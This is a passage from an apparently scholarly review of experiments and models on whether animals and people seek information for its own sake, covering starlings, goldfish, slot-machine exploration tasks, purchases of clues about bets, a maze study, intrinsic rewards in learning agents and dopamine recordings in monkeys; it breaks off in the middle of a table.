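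However, the argument works only if searching takes almost no time or the bird ignores search time. The bird has to find five informative prey for each catch, but only two uninformative ones. If each search takes $s$ seconds, a catch takes $5s + 10$ seconds with the informative prey and $2s + 20$ seconds with the uninformative prey, so the informative prey is better only if $s$ is less than about 3.3 seconds. If a search took 25 seconds, the gap between trials in the experiment, each catch would take 135 seconds with the informative prey and 70 with the uninformative prey. Even a bird that could abandon a chase should then choose the uninformative prey.

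Vasconcelos and colleagues reply that animals probably leave out search time when they compare options, because it is the same for every option. They add that wild birds usually meet one prey animal at a time and must decide whether to chase it or keep looking, so a poor method for comparing two at once might seldom harm them. This is plausible, but it means the birds' preference depends on two shortcuts that fail in the laboratory rather than one.

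A second experiment tested whether early information is what matters. When the colour appeared only at the end of the 10 seconds, too late to save a hunting bird any time, the starlings almost never chose the informative key. Another group received a signal only when no food was coming. These birds at first preferred the key with more food, but after a few days they chose the informative one about 98% of the time. They had presumably learned that no signal meant food.

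These results fit the hunting argument, but they also fit a dislike of waiting in doubt or a taste for looking forward to food. The accounts are compatible, since hunting might explain why birds came to have either feeling. A more direct rival is that the animals ignore the signal for no food, which *Inhibition and paradoxical choice* describes as part of most explanations. If so, the animals would be choosing the key for its good signal, without caring about uncertainty.

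### Goldfish that don't seem to care

If ordinary learning about good signals were enough to produce the preference, most animals capable of such learning should have it. Ajuwon, Monteiro and colleagues (2025) tested this with eight goldfish in *Do goldfish like to be informed?* Each fish could swim to either of two places, and both gave food half the time after five seconds. At one, a coloured circle immediately showed whether food was coming, while at the other the circles were uninformative. Choosing the informative place did not reduce or delay the food, so even a weak preference for information could have appeared.

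Over 30 days and more than 500 choices each, the fish developed no preference on average. They could tell the circles apart, though, since they stayed near the feeder when the circle meant food and swam away when it meant no food.

Ajuwon and colleagues suggest that some birds and mammals may have evolved a desire for information that goldfish lack. They also note that goldfish mostly suck up food and scavenge, so they have few chases to abandon. The second explanation would fit the hunting argument, but the researchers offered it after seeing the result, and it would need a test with fish that hunt.

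The fish may also not have found the good signal very attractive. When they could choose between the circle for certain food and a circle for a 50% chance of food, they chose the first only 46% of the time, whereas starlings strongly preferred it. An animal that doesn't prefer the sign of certain food has no reason to seek it out, so the experiment is weak evidence against the idea that birds are merely chasing good signals. The experiment also used only eight fish, and the five-second wait may have been too short, since longer waits strengthen the preference in other species.

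### Curiosity about what people will need

Human curiosity covers much more than food and money. In Dubey and Griffiths (2017), in *A rational analysis of curiosity*, the starting point is that people should be most curious about whatever would best prepare them for the future. Suppose that a person has met question $k$ a total of $h_k$ times, and knows the answer with probability $c_k = 1 - e^{-h_k}$, so that each meeting teaches a little less than the one before. If $p_k$ is the chance that they will need the answer, the value of everything they know is $V = \sum_k p_k c_k$. Curiosity is how quickly this value would rise if they learned more about the question:

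$$\Omega_k = \frac{dV}{dh_k} = p_k\,e^{-h_k} = p_k\,(1-c_k)$$

If a person is equally likely to need every answer, they should be most curious about the things they know least about. But in ordinary life, people are more likely to need what they have often met before. If $p_k$ grows in proportion to $h_k$, curiosity is highest for partly familiar things, where the person has about a 63% chance of knowing the answer. A hospital visitor might then be more curious about a relative's diagnosis that they half understand than about a disease they have never heard of.

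Dubey and Griffiths tested this with 40 trivia questions. People rated their curiosity about each question and their confidence that they knew the answer, and could then reveal any answer by waiting 10 seconds. Afterwards, they took a quiz on ten of the questions, which paid 8 cents per correct answer. In one group, the computer drew the quiz questions at random, and in the other, it favoured questions that the person had felt confident about. People knew which method it would use. In the random group, they mostly revealed answers they were unsure of. In the other group, they were most likely to reveal answers they were moderately sure of, as the theory predicts. The researchers excluded 78 of the 298 participants for revealing almost none or almost all of the answers.

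This shows that people adjust their search to what they will need, but here the answers were useful. With a random draw, each question had a one-in-four chance of appearing, so an answer was worth up to 2 cents. The ratings people gave before the quiz are more relevant to useless information. Both groups were most curious about questions they were moderately sure of, as Dubey and Griffiths expected from minds adapted to ordinary life. But the theory of information gaps predicts the same pattern without referring to future needs, so these ratings don't show which theory is right.

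### Why a useful thing might become rewarding

If finding things out usually helps an animal survive, evolution may have made it rewarding. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, give a general account of how this could happen. They separate *fitness*, which is how well an agent does by the standard of a designer or of natural selection, from the reward that the agent learns to pursue. The best reward function is the one that leads to the highest average fitness:

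$$r^{*} = \arg\max_{r}\; \mathbb{E}_{E}\big[F(h_{r,E})\big]$$

Here $h_{r,E}$ is everything that happens to an agent that learns with reward $r$ in environment $E$, $F$ is the resulting fitness, and the average is over all the environments the agent might encounter. This definition does not require the reward to be the same as fitness.

Singh and colleagues demonstrated the difference with simulated agents on a six-by-six grid that had food in one corner and water in another. An agent gained one point of fitness for each step it wasn't hungry. Drinking added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent couldn't eat. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each over lifetimes of 75,000 steps.

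Many reward functions did better than the best one based only on hunger, and all of these penalized thirst. The most successful one gave the agent a reward of −0.05 when it was hungry and thirsty, and −0.01 when it was only hungry. The size of this gap mattered a great deal, because agents drank plenty and ate too little if the reward for not being thirsty was too large.

These agents had to learn by trial and error that they needed to drink in order to eat, and a small penalty for thirst presumably got them to the water sooner. A designer who cared only about eating would therefore have a good reason to reward drinking too. An agent that already understood its world would not need that reward.

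Information might be like the water. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, argue that exploration probably became pleasant because it helped animals survive and reproduce. They point out that rats will cross electrified grids to explore new places, and that children start exploring so soon after birth that they can hardly have learned it leads to food. This is evidence that the urge to explore is inborn, but it doesn't show that the urge is specifically for information, because a new place also offers novelty, activity and surprise.

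### What would the reward be for?

An inborn reward has to depend on something the animal can detect, and the obvious candidates don't all lead to the same behaviour. *Merits of Curiosity*, a 2025 simulation study by Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues, compared six of them, including novelty (visiting places the agent has rarely seen), surprise (seeing things it thought unlikely) and information gain (changing its beliefs about how the environment works). The researchers scored the agents on how many places they discovered, how accurately they learned the environment and how evenly they spread their visits.

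With few exceptions, agents that sought information gain were the best at discovering places and learning the environment, and agents that sought novelty were the best at spreading their visits. But the rankings depended heavily on the environment. A mixture of novelty and information gain came close to the best result on all three measures and also helped agents collect outside rewards such as food. So evolution could plausibly have produced such a mixture, though a simulation can't show that it did.

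In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) proved that some of these rewards can lead even an agent that pursues them perfectly to favour the less informative of two options. In their main example, a machine has an alarm that will ring once after an unknown delay or not at all. An agent can inspect the machine, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but leaves the display permanently blank. Or it can play with the machine, which keeps the display producing random digits and colours but never reveals whether the alarm will ring. In either case, the agent will hear the alarm if it rings.

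Inspecting is more informative. The agent already knows the odds of each digit and colour, so it could produce an equally good random sequence by flipping coins, but coin flips wouldn't reveal whether the alarm will ring. Yet an agent rewarded for surprise will always choose to play, because the digits remain unpredictable however long it watches. An agent rewarded for seeing rare things will also choose to play if it collects rewards for at least 64 steps. So will one rewarded for controlling what it sees, because pressing the buttons affects the display.

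A reward for information gain does better, but it also has problems. In the version of the example that Viteri and colleagues analyse, the agent starts with 2 bits of uncertainty about the alarm. It will inspect if it prefers earlier rewards or collects them for a limited time. If it gives equal weight to every bit, however late, it gains 2 bits in total whatever it does, because a long enough silence makes it almost certain that the alarm will never ring. The agent is then indifferent, as a player with a fixed reward for each bit would be in the card game.

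Rewarding changes in belief can also go wrong. In another example, an agent can learn four unknown bits at once, or learn three of them one at a time and never learn the fourth. One measure of belief change adds up how far the probability of each possibility moves. The four bits have 16 equally likely combinations, so learning them all at once raises the probability of the true combination by 15/16 and lowers the probabilities of the rest by a total of 15/16, for a score of 1.875. Learning a single bit scores 1, so learning three in a row scores 3. An agent with this reward will choose to learn only three bits, because learning them one at a time changes its beliefs more often.

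More encouragingly, Viteri and colleagues also proved that if there are finitely many ways the world could be, and the agent gives each a nonzero probability and counts all the information it will ever gain equally, then a more informative way of exploring always earns a higher total. An animal or a person with a simpler reward, such as one for novelty, could still learn a great deal in most places. But they would sometimes be attracted to things that taught them nothing, and an observer who saw only those occasions could easily think they wanted information when they wanted novelty.

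### Useful for survival, wanted for its own sake

People like sweet tastes, probably because sugar was a good source of energy for their ancestors. But someone who puts a calorie-free sweetener in their coffee knows that it provides no energy and wants the sweetness for its own sake.

Curiosity could work in the same way. It might exist because information helped people's ancestors find food and avoid danger, while a curious person today simply wants to know. "Intrinsic reward" would then describe the person's motive, and "heuristic" would explain why people have it. The preference would still be terminal by the definition used here. So even if curiosity is usually useful, as the birds and the simulations suggest, people may still want some information for its own sake.

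The two explanations do make different predictions if the person follows the heuristic because they expect it to be useful. Such a person should stop looking once they see that looking is useless here, just as a driver stops checking the traffic once every other road is closed. Someone who finds it rewarding to know should continue, at least while they give up little to do so.

The evidence so far mostly suggests that people keep seeking information after learning that they can't use it. Many of the New York students still paid after working out that they would choose the same box either way, though the exercise may have put some others off, and players of the card game showed no clear loss of interest. The starlings are more striking, because they had up to 420 trials a day in which to learn that the signals couldn't help them, and one group preferred the informative key more strongly as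 it gained experience. This is hard to explain by a rule that birds drop when it stops helping them.

Some exploration does fade. Sosa and Treviño (2026), in *Dynamic salience as a basis for behavioural meta-malleability*, describe an experiment in which untrained rats reared up towards a light or touched it when it came on, but did so less and less when nothing followed. The rats may have learned that the light was useless, or the light may just have stopped being new. Singh and colleagues report that the opportunity to explore keeps its appeal without any further link to food, whereas a learned signal for food loses its appeal unless food keeps following it. They take this as a sign that exploration is rewarding in itself.

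Neither outcome would be conclusive on its own. People can tire of things they want for their own sake, and they can also keep up a habit they know is pointless, like someone who reaches for the light switch during a power cut. A better test would have two groups play the same lottery for equally long, so that they were equally bored and equally practised, and then show one group, from its own results, that looking had never changed what anyone won. If that group then stopped paying to look sooner than the other, its members had probably been following a rule they expected to be useful.

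## When information is useful, do people seek more of it than they need?

Another way to test whether people want information for its own sake is to take useful information, work out how much it is worth, and see whether people seek more of it than its value justifies. Any excess might reflect such a desire, but it could also come from habit or a mistake.

Exploring is more useful when more choices are still to come. In the restaurant example, trying the new place with $n$ dinners left adds an average of $1.5(n-1)$ points over the later dinners, which is zero on the last night. So a person who explores only to choose better should explore more when many choices remain, and not at all when only one is left. A person who also likes finding things out should still explore a little at the last choice.

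Rich and Gureckis (2018), in *Exploratory choice reflects the future value of information*, found that when people decide whether to explore an option, they consider how often they will encounter it again, even if they don't know exactly how many times.

### Two slot machines and a known number of plays

The usual test of this prediction is the *Horizon Task*, which Wilson and colleagues introduced in 2014. Players choose repeatedly between two slot machines and try to collect as many points as possible. *Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration* explains that each machine's payouts vary around its own average, with a standard deviation of 8 points. The averages stay the same within a game but can change between games, so players have to learn them again in each game.

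For the first four plays of each game, the experimenters tell the player which machine to use. In some games the player tries one machine once and the other three times, and in others the player tries each machine twice. The player then gets either one free choice or six, and knows in advance which it will be.

The four forced plays solve a problem that affects most experiments on exploration. People who choose freely mostly play the machine they like, so they soon know most about the one they think is best. An observer then can't tell whether they avoid the other machine because it seems worse or because they know less about it. Forced plays let researchers tell these reasons apart, but only until players start choosing for themselves, so researchers concentrate on the first free choice.

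They usually describe that choice with a formula like this:

$$P(\text{less-known machine}) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\!\big(-(\Delta R + A)/\sigma\big)}$$

$\Delta R$ is how many more points the less-known machine has given on average (negative if it has given fewer). $A$ is the *information bonus*, the extra value in points that the player places on a machine for being informative, and $\sigma$ measures how unpredictable the player is. Suppose the less-known machine has given 4 points fewer on average than the other, and $\sigma = 4$. A player with no information bonus chooses it 27% of the time, while a player with a bonus of 6 points chooses it 62% of the time.

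*Directed exploration* means choosing an option because it is informative. It appears as a higher $A$ when six choices remain than when one does. *Random exploration* appears as a higher $\sigma$. It can also be useful, because a player who sometimes picks the worse-looking machine by chance may discover that it is better. Random exploration is easiest to measure in games with two plays of each machine, because neither machine is more informative and $A$ drops out. With the same 4-point gap, doubling $\sigma$ from 4 to 8 raises the share of choices that go to the worse-looking machine from 27% to 38%.

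*The dynamics of explore–exploit decisions reveal a signal-to-noise mechanism for random exploration* reports that both directed and random exploration increase with the number of choices left. In a related game with more options, *Value-free random exploration is linked to impulsivity* found a large shift towards less-known options in longer games. The two kinds of exploration seem to depend on different abilities. *A causal role for right frontopolar cortex* reports that an area at the front of the brain contributes to directed but not random exploration, and *The dynamics of explore-exploit decisions suggest a threshold mechanism* reports that older adults do less random exploration.

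### What people do at the last choice

The increase in $A$ fits the prediction that people explore when it is useful, but it cannot show whether they also like information for its own sake. Someone who would always give up 3 points to learn something has an extra 3 points in $A$ whether one choice remains or six, so subtracting one value of $A$ from the other removes those points. *The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans* treats this as an advantage, because the games with one free choice provide a baseline for how much each person likes or avoids the unknown. Evidence of a taste for information would have to come from that baseline. If people have such a taste, $A$ should still be positive when one choice remains and nothing they learn can help.

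The best recent evidence suggests that people do not seek more information than they need. Witte, Thalmann and Schulz (2025), in *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks but not linked to personality*, gave the Horizon Task and two other slot-machine games to 236 people, 175 of whom played again six weeks later. Directed exploration, measured as how much more players favored the less-known machine in long games (six choices left) than in short ones (one choice left), was clearly positive both times. But in the long games alone, players only slightly preferred the less-known machine in the first session and had no detectable preference in the second. The difference came mostly from players avoiding the less-known machine in the short games.

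Players may still have had a taste for information, because $A$ is the net effect of everything that attracts people to the less-known machine or puts them off it. A player who would give up 3 points to learn more and 5 to avoid the unknown has an $A$ of −2.

Even a player who cares only about points may seem to avoid less-known machines. A single high payout is partly luck, so the player should expect the next one to be lower. Suppose machines average 50 points across all games, with a standard deviation of 14. If one machine has paid 70 on its only play and another has averaged 70 over three plays, the player should expect about 65 points from the first and 68 from the second. If both have paid 30, the player should expect about 35 from the first and 32 from the second, and so choose the less-known machine. These effects may cancel out over many games, but a player who expects machines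 to pay less than they do will tend to prefer the better-known one.

Witte and colleagues also found that exploring was much less useful in the Horizon Task than the task's design implies. With their payouts, trying the less-known machine in a long game never changed which machine a player should have judged better, because the four forced plays had already given players enough information. With payouts from an earlier experiment, it changed that judgment in 12.5% of the games where players knew less about one machine, and about three-quarters of those changes were correct. So the increase in exploration when six choices remained was hardly useful either, although players could not easily have known that.

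Another game had four machines whose average payouts kept drifting over 200 choices, so a machine that had been poor earlier might have become the best. Players would have earned much more by seeking out the uncertain machines, but on average they avoided them in both sessions. In a third game, with two machines, players slightly preferred the more uncertain one, but this preference reversed after about five choices. In these games people explored less than they needed to.

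In *Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty*, people explored without rewards, then took a test on what they had learned. They mostly chose uncertain options, but avoided them when they were very uncertain about everything. They may have been trying to save effort. People with limited memory may do better to learn a few things properly before they add more.

Children are more likely than adults to explore too much. *Beyond Rewards*, a set of studies on how children and adults explore, notes that American children aged 3 to 8 often choose uncertain options even when this reduces their rewards and adults have told them to seek rewards. Adults explore much less. A child has more future choices to prepare for than an adult, so a general habit of exploring would be more useful to a child, even if it doesn't help in a particular game.

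### When the answer comes anyway

One way to test why people explore more in longer games is to show them the results of both options whatever they choose, so they don't need to pick the less-known option to learn about it. Nussenbaum and Daw (2024) did this in *Individual differences in strategic exploration may reflect rational consideration of learning*. They tested 163 adults on a version of the Horizon Task that they had designed to suit children too. Players picked apples from two trees and tried to get the largest ones. After three forced picks from one tree and one from the other, either one or four monkeys appeared to show how many free picks were left. In half of the 160 games, players saw only the apple they had picked, and in the other half they also saw the apple they would have got from the other tree.

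Players chose the less-known tree more often when four picks remained, even though seeing both apples should have removed the effect of game length. The effect was not reliably smaller than in the ordinary games.

Nussenbaum and Daw suggest that people learn less from apples they only see than from apples they pick. In later choices, players gave the apples they had not picked about 77% as much weight as the ones they had, so choosing the less-known tree would still teach them more. In support of this, players who learned most from the other tree's apples also reduced their exploring most when they could see both. But the researchers acknowledge two other explanations that would not require any interest in information. People may take more risks when they have choices left to make up for a bad result, or they may follow a rule such as exploring whenever they see several monkeys.

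The same experiment gives weak evidence that people value useless information. Overall, players chose the less-known tree more often when that was the only way to see its apple. This is better evidence than a positive $A$ in the ordinary task would be, because players were equally unsure about the less-known tree in both kinds of game, so a dislike of the unknown cannot explain the difference. If players also did this with only one pick left, they were seeking information they could not use. They may have, since the effect of seeing both apples did not clearly depend on the length of the game, but Nussenbaum and Daw do not report a separate test for the last pick. Another possible explanation is that people play safe when they know they will see what they missed.

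### Buying information about a bet

A slot machine gives players information and points together, so it is hard to tell how much they would pay for the information alone. Kobayashi and Hsu (2019), in *Common neural code for reward and information value*, sold the information separately. Thirty-seven people in a brain scanner considered bets with an even chance of winning one sum or losing another, such as winning \$9 or losing \$6. They first said whether they would accept the bet, and could then buy a clue about the outcome. The weakest clues would change the chance of winning to either 2 in 3 or 1 in 3, stronger ones would change it to either 5 in 6 or 1 in 6, and the strongest would reveal the outcome. After seeing the clue, they would be able to change their decision.

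For a player who cares only about average winnings, the value of each clue follows from the formula for instrumental value. Without a clue, the bet of \$9 against \$6 is worth \$1.50. Suppose the player buys the second clue. Good news makes the bet worth \$6.50, and bad news makes it worth −\$3.50, so the player would then decline it and get nothing. The average with the clue is \$3.25, which makes the clue worth \$1.75. The last row of the table shows how much uncertainty about the result each clue removes:

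| | Odds of 2 in 3 or 1 in 3 | Odds of 5 in 6 or 1 in 6 | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win \$9 or lose \$6 | \$0.50 | \$1.75 | \$3.00 |
| Win \$12 or lose \$3 | \$0 | \$0.25 | \$1.50 |
| Bits of information | 0.08 | 0.35 | 1 |

The same clue is worth much less for the second bet, because the player would usually accept that bet whatever the clue revealed. So someone who wants useful information should pay more for a clue about the first bet, while someone who values every bit of information equally should pay the same for both.

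Kobayashi and Hsu calculated these values, allowing for how players felt about risks and losses. They found that people bought clues more often when the clues were more useful. Kendall's tau, a measure of how well two rankings agree, was 0.62. Ignoring ties, this means that people bought the more useful clue more often in about 81% of pairs. Usefulness predicted purchases far better than a fixed bonus for any clue or a bonus for each bit of information.

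But people also bought too many clues, especially about the better bets. To explain this, Kobayashi and Hsu added a taste for early news of the kind that Kreps and Porteus had described. If $E_+$, $E_-$ and $E_0$ are the values of the bet after good news, after bad news and without any news, then, leaving out the price, the player compares

$$\tfrac12\,\phi\big(\max[E_+,0]\big)+\tfrac12\,\phi\big(\max[E_-,0]\big) \quad\text{with}\quad \phi\big(\max[E_0,0]\big)$$

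The zeros appear because the player can always decline. If $\phi$ curves upwards, good prospects count for disproportionately more, which makes information more attractive than its usefulness alone would. With $\phi(x) = x^{1.2}$, for example, the clue whose usefulness is worth \$1.75 is worth about \$2.15 to the player, who would therefore pay \$2 for it.

With this addition, tau rose from 0.62 to 0.87, which means that the model ranked pairs of clues correctly about 94% of the time. The addition also accounted for the extra purchases about better bets. The expanded model had more parameters to adjust, but the researchers tested each model on people whose choices they had not used to fit it, so flexibility alone probably doesn't explain the improvement. Adding a fixed bonus or a bonus for each bit of information made no clear difference.

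Kobayashi and Hsu call the extra part anticipatory utility, but their evidence for savouring is indirect. Players received the clues they had bought only after the scan, just before the experimenters settled the bets, so they probably had little time to look forward to a win. They may instead have wanted to feel confident about accepting a bet, as the students who paid before choosing a box in Eliaz and Schotter's experiment seem to have done. Kobayashi and Hsu's experiment also provides little evidence about dread, because players could escape most bad prospects by declining the bet.

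Kobayashi and Hsu used the scans to test whether the brain represents the value of a clue in the same way as the value of a bet. They trained a computer program to estimate a bet's value from the pattern of activity in the striatum, an area deep in the brain that responds to rewards. The program also predicted a clue's value from the activity recorded when players saw the clue. Its predictions were better than chance, even after the researchers controlled for the value of the bet. A program trained on clues also predicted the value of bets, both from activity in the striatum and from activity in two areas of the frontal cortex.

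The scanner measures changes in blood flow over areas that contain many neurons, so different neurons could still represent the two kinds of value. Because the clues were useful, the value the program predicted also combined their usefulness with the extra part. The result therefore does not show that the brain treats useless knowledge as rewarding.

A later experiment, reported in *Dynamic Representation of the Subjective Value of Information* (Kobayashi, Lee and colleagues, 2021), separated the wish to earn more from the wish to be right. Players saw 20 or 30 beads from a jar that held either 60% face beads and 40% house beads or the reverse. They had to bet on which jar it was, and a correct bet on one of the jars paid more. Before betting, they could draw more beads for a small fee.

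A player who only wants to identify the jar should draw most when they have drawn equal numbers of the two kinds of bead, because the jar is most uncertain then. A player who wants to earn more should draw most when the bets are equally good. With the payments in this experiment, that happened when the evidence favoured the lower-paying jar by about five beads. Each bead multiplies the odds by 1.5, so the higher-paying jar then has only about a 12% chance of being the right one. The draws shifted in this direction, as they should if people wanted the beads to help them choose a bet.

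### A maze with a noisy television in it

In most of these games, one or two choices were enough to get the information. Exploring an unfamiliar city or a new subject takes many steps, often with no reward along the way, and people may then need an inner signal to guide them. A poor signal can mislead an explorer, as a reward for surprise did with the machine that displayed random digits. Machine-learning researchers call this the *noisy-TV problem*, because an explorer rewarded for surprise might watch random static on a television forever.

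In *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025) built a maze of this kind for people. Its 61 locations were pictures on a screen, and players moved by choosing one of three disks below each picture. Six of the pictures formed a path to a goal, and two were traps that sent players back towards the start. At the fourth picture on the path, one disk led into a region of 50 pictures with no rewards. There, one disk always led back to the path, while the other two took players to another of the 50 pictures at random.

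The researchers told players that the maze contained three goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, and that they had to reach a goal five times. They did not tell players the maze's size or layout. Each player kept reaching the same goal, because the last step almost never led to the other two. That goal was worth 2 francs for 21 of the 57 people in the analysis, 3 francs for 19 and 4 francs for 17. After the first round, players who had found the 2-franc goal still had good reason to look for a better one, but players who had found the 4-franc goal did not.

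The random region helps to distinguish three kinds of inner reward. Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025), in *From Curiosity to Competence*, a simulation study, give typical formulas for novelty and information gain. Novelty is $-\log_2(N_s/N)$, where $N_s$ is how often the player has seen picture $s$ and $N$ is the total number of pictures seen. Information gain measures how far an observation changes the player's beliefs about where each move leads. Surprise can be written as $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability the player gave to what happened. The three rewards lead to different predictions:

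| What the player finds rewarding | What should happen in the random region |
|---|---|
| Novelty | Interest lasts, because 50 pictures share the visits and each stays fairly rare |
| Surprise | Interest lasts, because the next picture is always unpredictable |
| Information gain | Interest fades as the player learns that the jumps are random |

A player who has made 200 moves, half of them in the random region, has seen each picture there about twice and each of the other eight pictures about 12 times. A picture's novelty is then about 6.6 bits in the random region and 4 bits elsewhere. A jump that could lead to any of the 50 pictures gives about 5.6 bits of surprise, however many times the player has made it, while a familiar step along the path gives none. But once the player knows that the jumps are random, they learn almost nothing from another one.

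During the first round, players learned to avoid the traps, and the share of their moves in the random region rose by about 14 percentage points from the first half of the round to the second. In later rounds, players who had found a less valuable goal searched for longer and spent more of their time in the random region (the correlations with the goal's value were about −0.49 and −0.54). The 2-franc players searched for as long in the fifth round as in the second. If they had been learning as efficiently as possible and wanted only to learn, their interest in the region should have faded.

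Modirshanechi and colleagues fitted a model in which players add up two kinds of value, one for money and one for an inner reward:

$$P(a) \propto \exp\!\big(\beta_{\text{ext}}\,Q_{\text{ext}}(a) + \beta_{\text{int}}\,Q_{\text{int}}(a)\big)$$

$Q_{\text{ext}}$ is the money a player can expect after choosing disk $a$, and $Q_{\text{int}}$ is the expected inner reward. The weights $\beta$ could change after the first round, depending on which goal the player had found. The researchers compared versions of the model whose inner reward was novelty, surprise or information gain, and one with no inner reward. The novelty version best predicted new players' choices, followed by the information gain version. It was also the novelty version that most closely matched 43 statistics of people's behavior, and it did so in each of the three groups. This version predicted more than 40% of individual moves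 in the first round and more than 60% in the last, compared with 33% by chance.

These models have about 30 parameters, and Modirshanechi and colleagues describe them as ways to summarise thousands of moves, not as firm theories of how people think. The comparison also depends on how well people learn. Someone who forgets where the jumps led could keep gaining information from them for much longer than an ideal learner. It is somewhat reassuring that, in a map test afterwards, at least 75% of players correctly drew each link between pictures on the path, and 30 of the 57 drew the whole path. About 28% connected the fourth picture to the one random picture in the test. Half of these players had never made that move, so they had understood something about the region and were not just remembering individual steps.

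The 4-franc players are the most relevant to useless information, because they had already found the best prize. Some of them still spent time in the random region, where they had nothing more to win, so the prospect of money cannot explain their exploring. But they may have hoped to find a quicker way back to the same goal, which would have been a sensible reason to explore. Some may have been lost, since their maps were the least accurate of the three groups, with an average score of about 0.44 compared with 0.56 for the 2-franc players, on a scale where chance is 0. They also gave up only time to explore, not money.

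If these players enjoyed the random region, novelty may have attracted them more than knowledge did. A person can enjoy seeing a rare picture without learning anything from it. Modirshanechi and colleagues compare the players' behaviour to endless scrolling on social media, where people keep looking for new videos although they have better things to do. They also caution that people who explore to find a prize may have different motives from people who seek information they cannot use.

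### Curiosity about what can be learned

Alternatively, people may enjoy getting better at something. A learner's *learning progress* is the rate at which their errors are falling. Suppose someone practises three tasks for ten minutes each. Their accuracy rises from 95% to 96% on an easy task and from 50% to 70% on a harder one, and stays at 50% on a task that is pure chance. A person attracted by uncertainty might prefer the task of pure chance, while one attracted by progress would choose the harder task, where they improve most. A reward for progress therefore makes a learner less likely to get stuck watching the noisy television.

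In 2021, Ten, Kaushik, Oudeyer and Gottlieb let people choose freely among learning activities of different difficulty, one of which was impossible to learn. The models that best predicted people's choices included learning progress and a tendency to avoid activities that were too easy. This suggests that people track how fast they are improving and use that to decide what to study.

In the maze, however, novelty predicted players' moves better than information gain did, and Modirshanechi and colleagues count rewards for progress as a form of information gain. The tasks may explain the difference. People who answer questions and find out whether they were right can easily tell if they are improving. Players in the maze received no such feedback and were looking for money, so the unfamiliarity of a picture may have been the easiest sign to follow. People may well use different signals in different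 situations.

A preference for learning progress could be terminal or instrumental. Some people enjoy getting better at chess with no further aim. But progress is also a good sign that more practice will improve the skill, so someone who wanted only the eventual skill might choose the same activities. To distinguish these motives, an experimenter could let people choose what to practise one last time, after making clear that they would never use the skill again.

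### How much does usefulness leave unexplained?

People in the card game by Bennett and colleagues gave up money for information they could not use, yet people avoided the less-known slot machine at the last choice. One possible reason is that the information in the card game mattered more to players. The informative cards showed them whether they had won, while one more play of a slot machine only gives them a slightly better idea of the average payout of a machine they will never use again. On the account of Golman and colleagues, few players would be curious about something so unimportant to them. It also gives them no good news to savour. Avoiding the less-known machine at the last choice is therefore evidence against a general appetite for information, but people could still have a strong wish to know about things that matter to them.

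When people can act on information, its usefulness explains most of the pattern in what they buy, but it explains less about when they explore. Players chose less-known options more often in longer games, even when they would see both results whichever they chose, or when exploring was very unlikely to improve their choices. A simple exploration heuristic, such as trying less familiar things when there is plenty of time, would produce this behaviour without any liking for information.

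Such a rule does not easily explain why people bought extra clues about bets. Each clue had a stated price, and people bought too many mainly when the bet was good, which looks more like a wish for good news or confidence. These purchases are the best evidence here that people pay for more than usefulness. The 4-franc players' wandering is weaker evidence because it had no price and could have had several other causes.

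Any estimate of how much information people seek beyond what is useful also depends on how researchers calculate usefulness. If they assume perfect memory, a forgetful person who sensibly checks something twice will seem to want information for its own sake. If they ignore people's dislike of the unknown, they may miss a real taste for information that this dislike cancels out. Comparing people's choices with an ideal calculation can therefore overestimate or underestimate that taste, so it is safer to compare two versions of the same game that differ only in whether the information can be used.

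## Does the brain treat information as a reward, and would that settle the matter?

People's choices are compatible with several motives, so some researchers have recorded brain activity to help distinguish them. Certain neurons respond when an animal gets more food or water than it expected. If the same neurons respond to the prospect of useless information, that may suggest animals want information for its own sake.

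### Dopamine neurons and early news

Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka (2009), in *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal preference for advance information about upcoming rewards*, let two macaque monkeys choose between two coloured targets. A few seconds later the monkey got a large or a small drink of water, with equal chances whichever target it had picked. One target led to a shape that showed which drink was coming, and the other led to a meaningless shape. Within days, one monkey was choosing the informative target about 80% of the time, and the other monkey was choosing it almost always.

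Early news might have helped a monkey get its mouth ready for a large drink and enjoy the water more, so the researchers added a second shape that always revealed the size of the drink well before it arrived. The monkeys still preferred to find out as early as possible. When the researchers swapped the meanings of the two colours, the monkeys switched to the newly informative one.

Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka then recorded 47 neurons in the midbrain that appeared to release dopamine and that responded to the value of water. Such neurons usually signal a *reward prediction error*, firing in a burst when things look better than expected and pausing briefly when things look worse. Here they fired more for a shape that predicted a large drink than for one that predicted a small one. They also fired more when the informative target appeared than when the uninformative one did. In the monkey whose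 preference varied, the difference between the two targets was larger on days when it chose information more often (a correlation of 0.44).

Iigaya and colleagues describe a 2011 follow-up by Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka with three targets. One always led to an informative cue, one did so half the time, and one never did. The monkeys preferred them in that order. The researchers recorded from neurons in the lateral habenula, a small structure deep in the brain that influences dopamine neurons. These neurons responded differently to the same informative cue depending on which target the monkey had chosen. The cue is fully expected after a target that always leads to information, but better than expected after one that does so only half the time. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka concluded that the neurons signal *information prediction errors* as well as ordinary reward prediction errors, and that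 animals give information a value of its own.

### What people and monkeys will give up

Bromberg-Martin, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *A neural mechanism for conserved value computations integrating information and rewards*, gave people and monkeys nearly the same task. The 565 people in the analysis chose between two offers at a time, each showing four stacks of coins worth a cent apiece. The computer picked one stack from the chosen offer at random and added it to the person's winnings. The colour of an offer showed whether the person would find out which stack they had won. Four monkeys made similar choices for juice, but always learned the result shortly before they drank.

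People chose informative offers 69% of the time and would give up about 1 cent for the information, or 17% of the average prize. They would give up 1.06 cents when the prize was uncertain, but also 0.72 cents when all the stacks were the same height and the "information" told them nothing new. So about two-thirds of the 1.06 cents seems to have had little to do with uncertainty about the prize. Bromberg-Martin and colleagues suggest that people who gave up money when the stacks were the same height wanted an extra visual signal or confirmation that the money was theirs.

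Uncertainty did matter, however, and the experiment was able to test which kind. These are two of the offers people saw, with three ways of measuring how uncertain they are:

| Four stacks, in coins | Bits | Range | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 10, 10 | 1 | 8 | 4 |
| 2, 6, 6, 10 | 1.5 | 8 | 2.8 |

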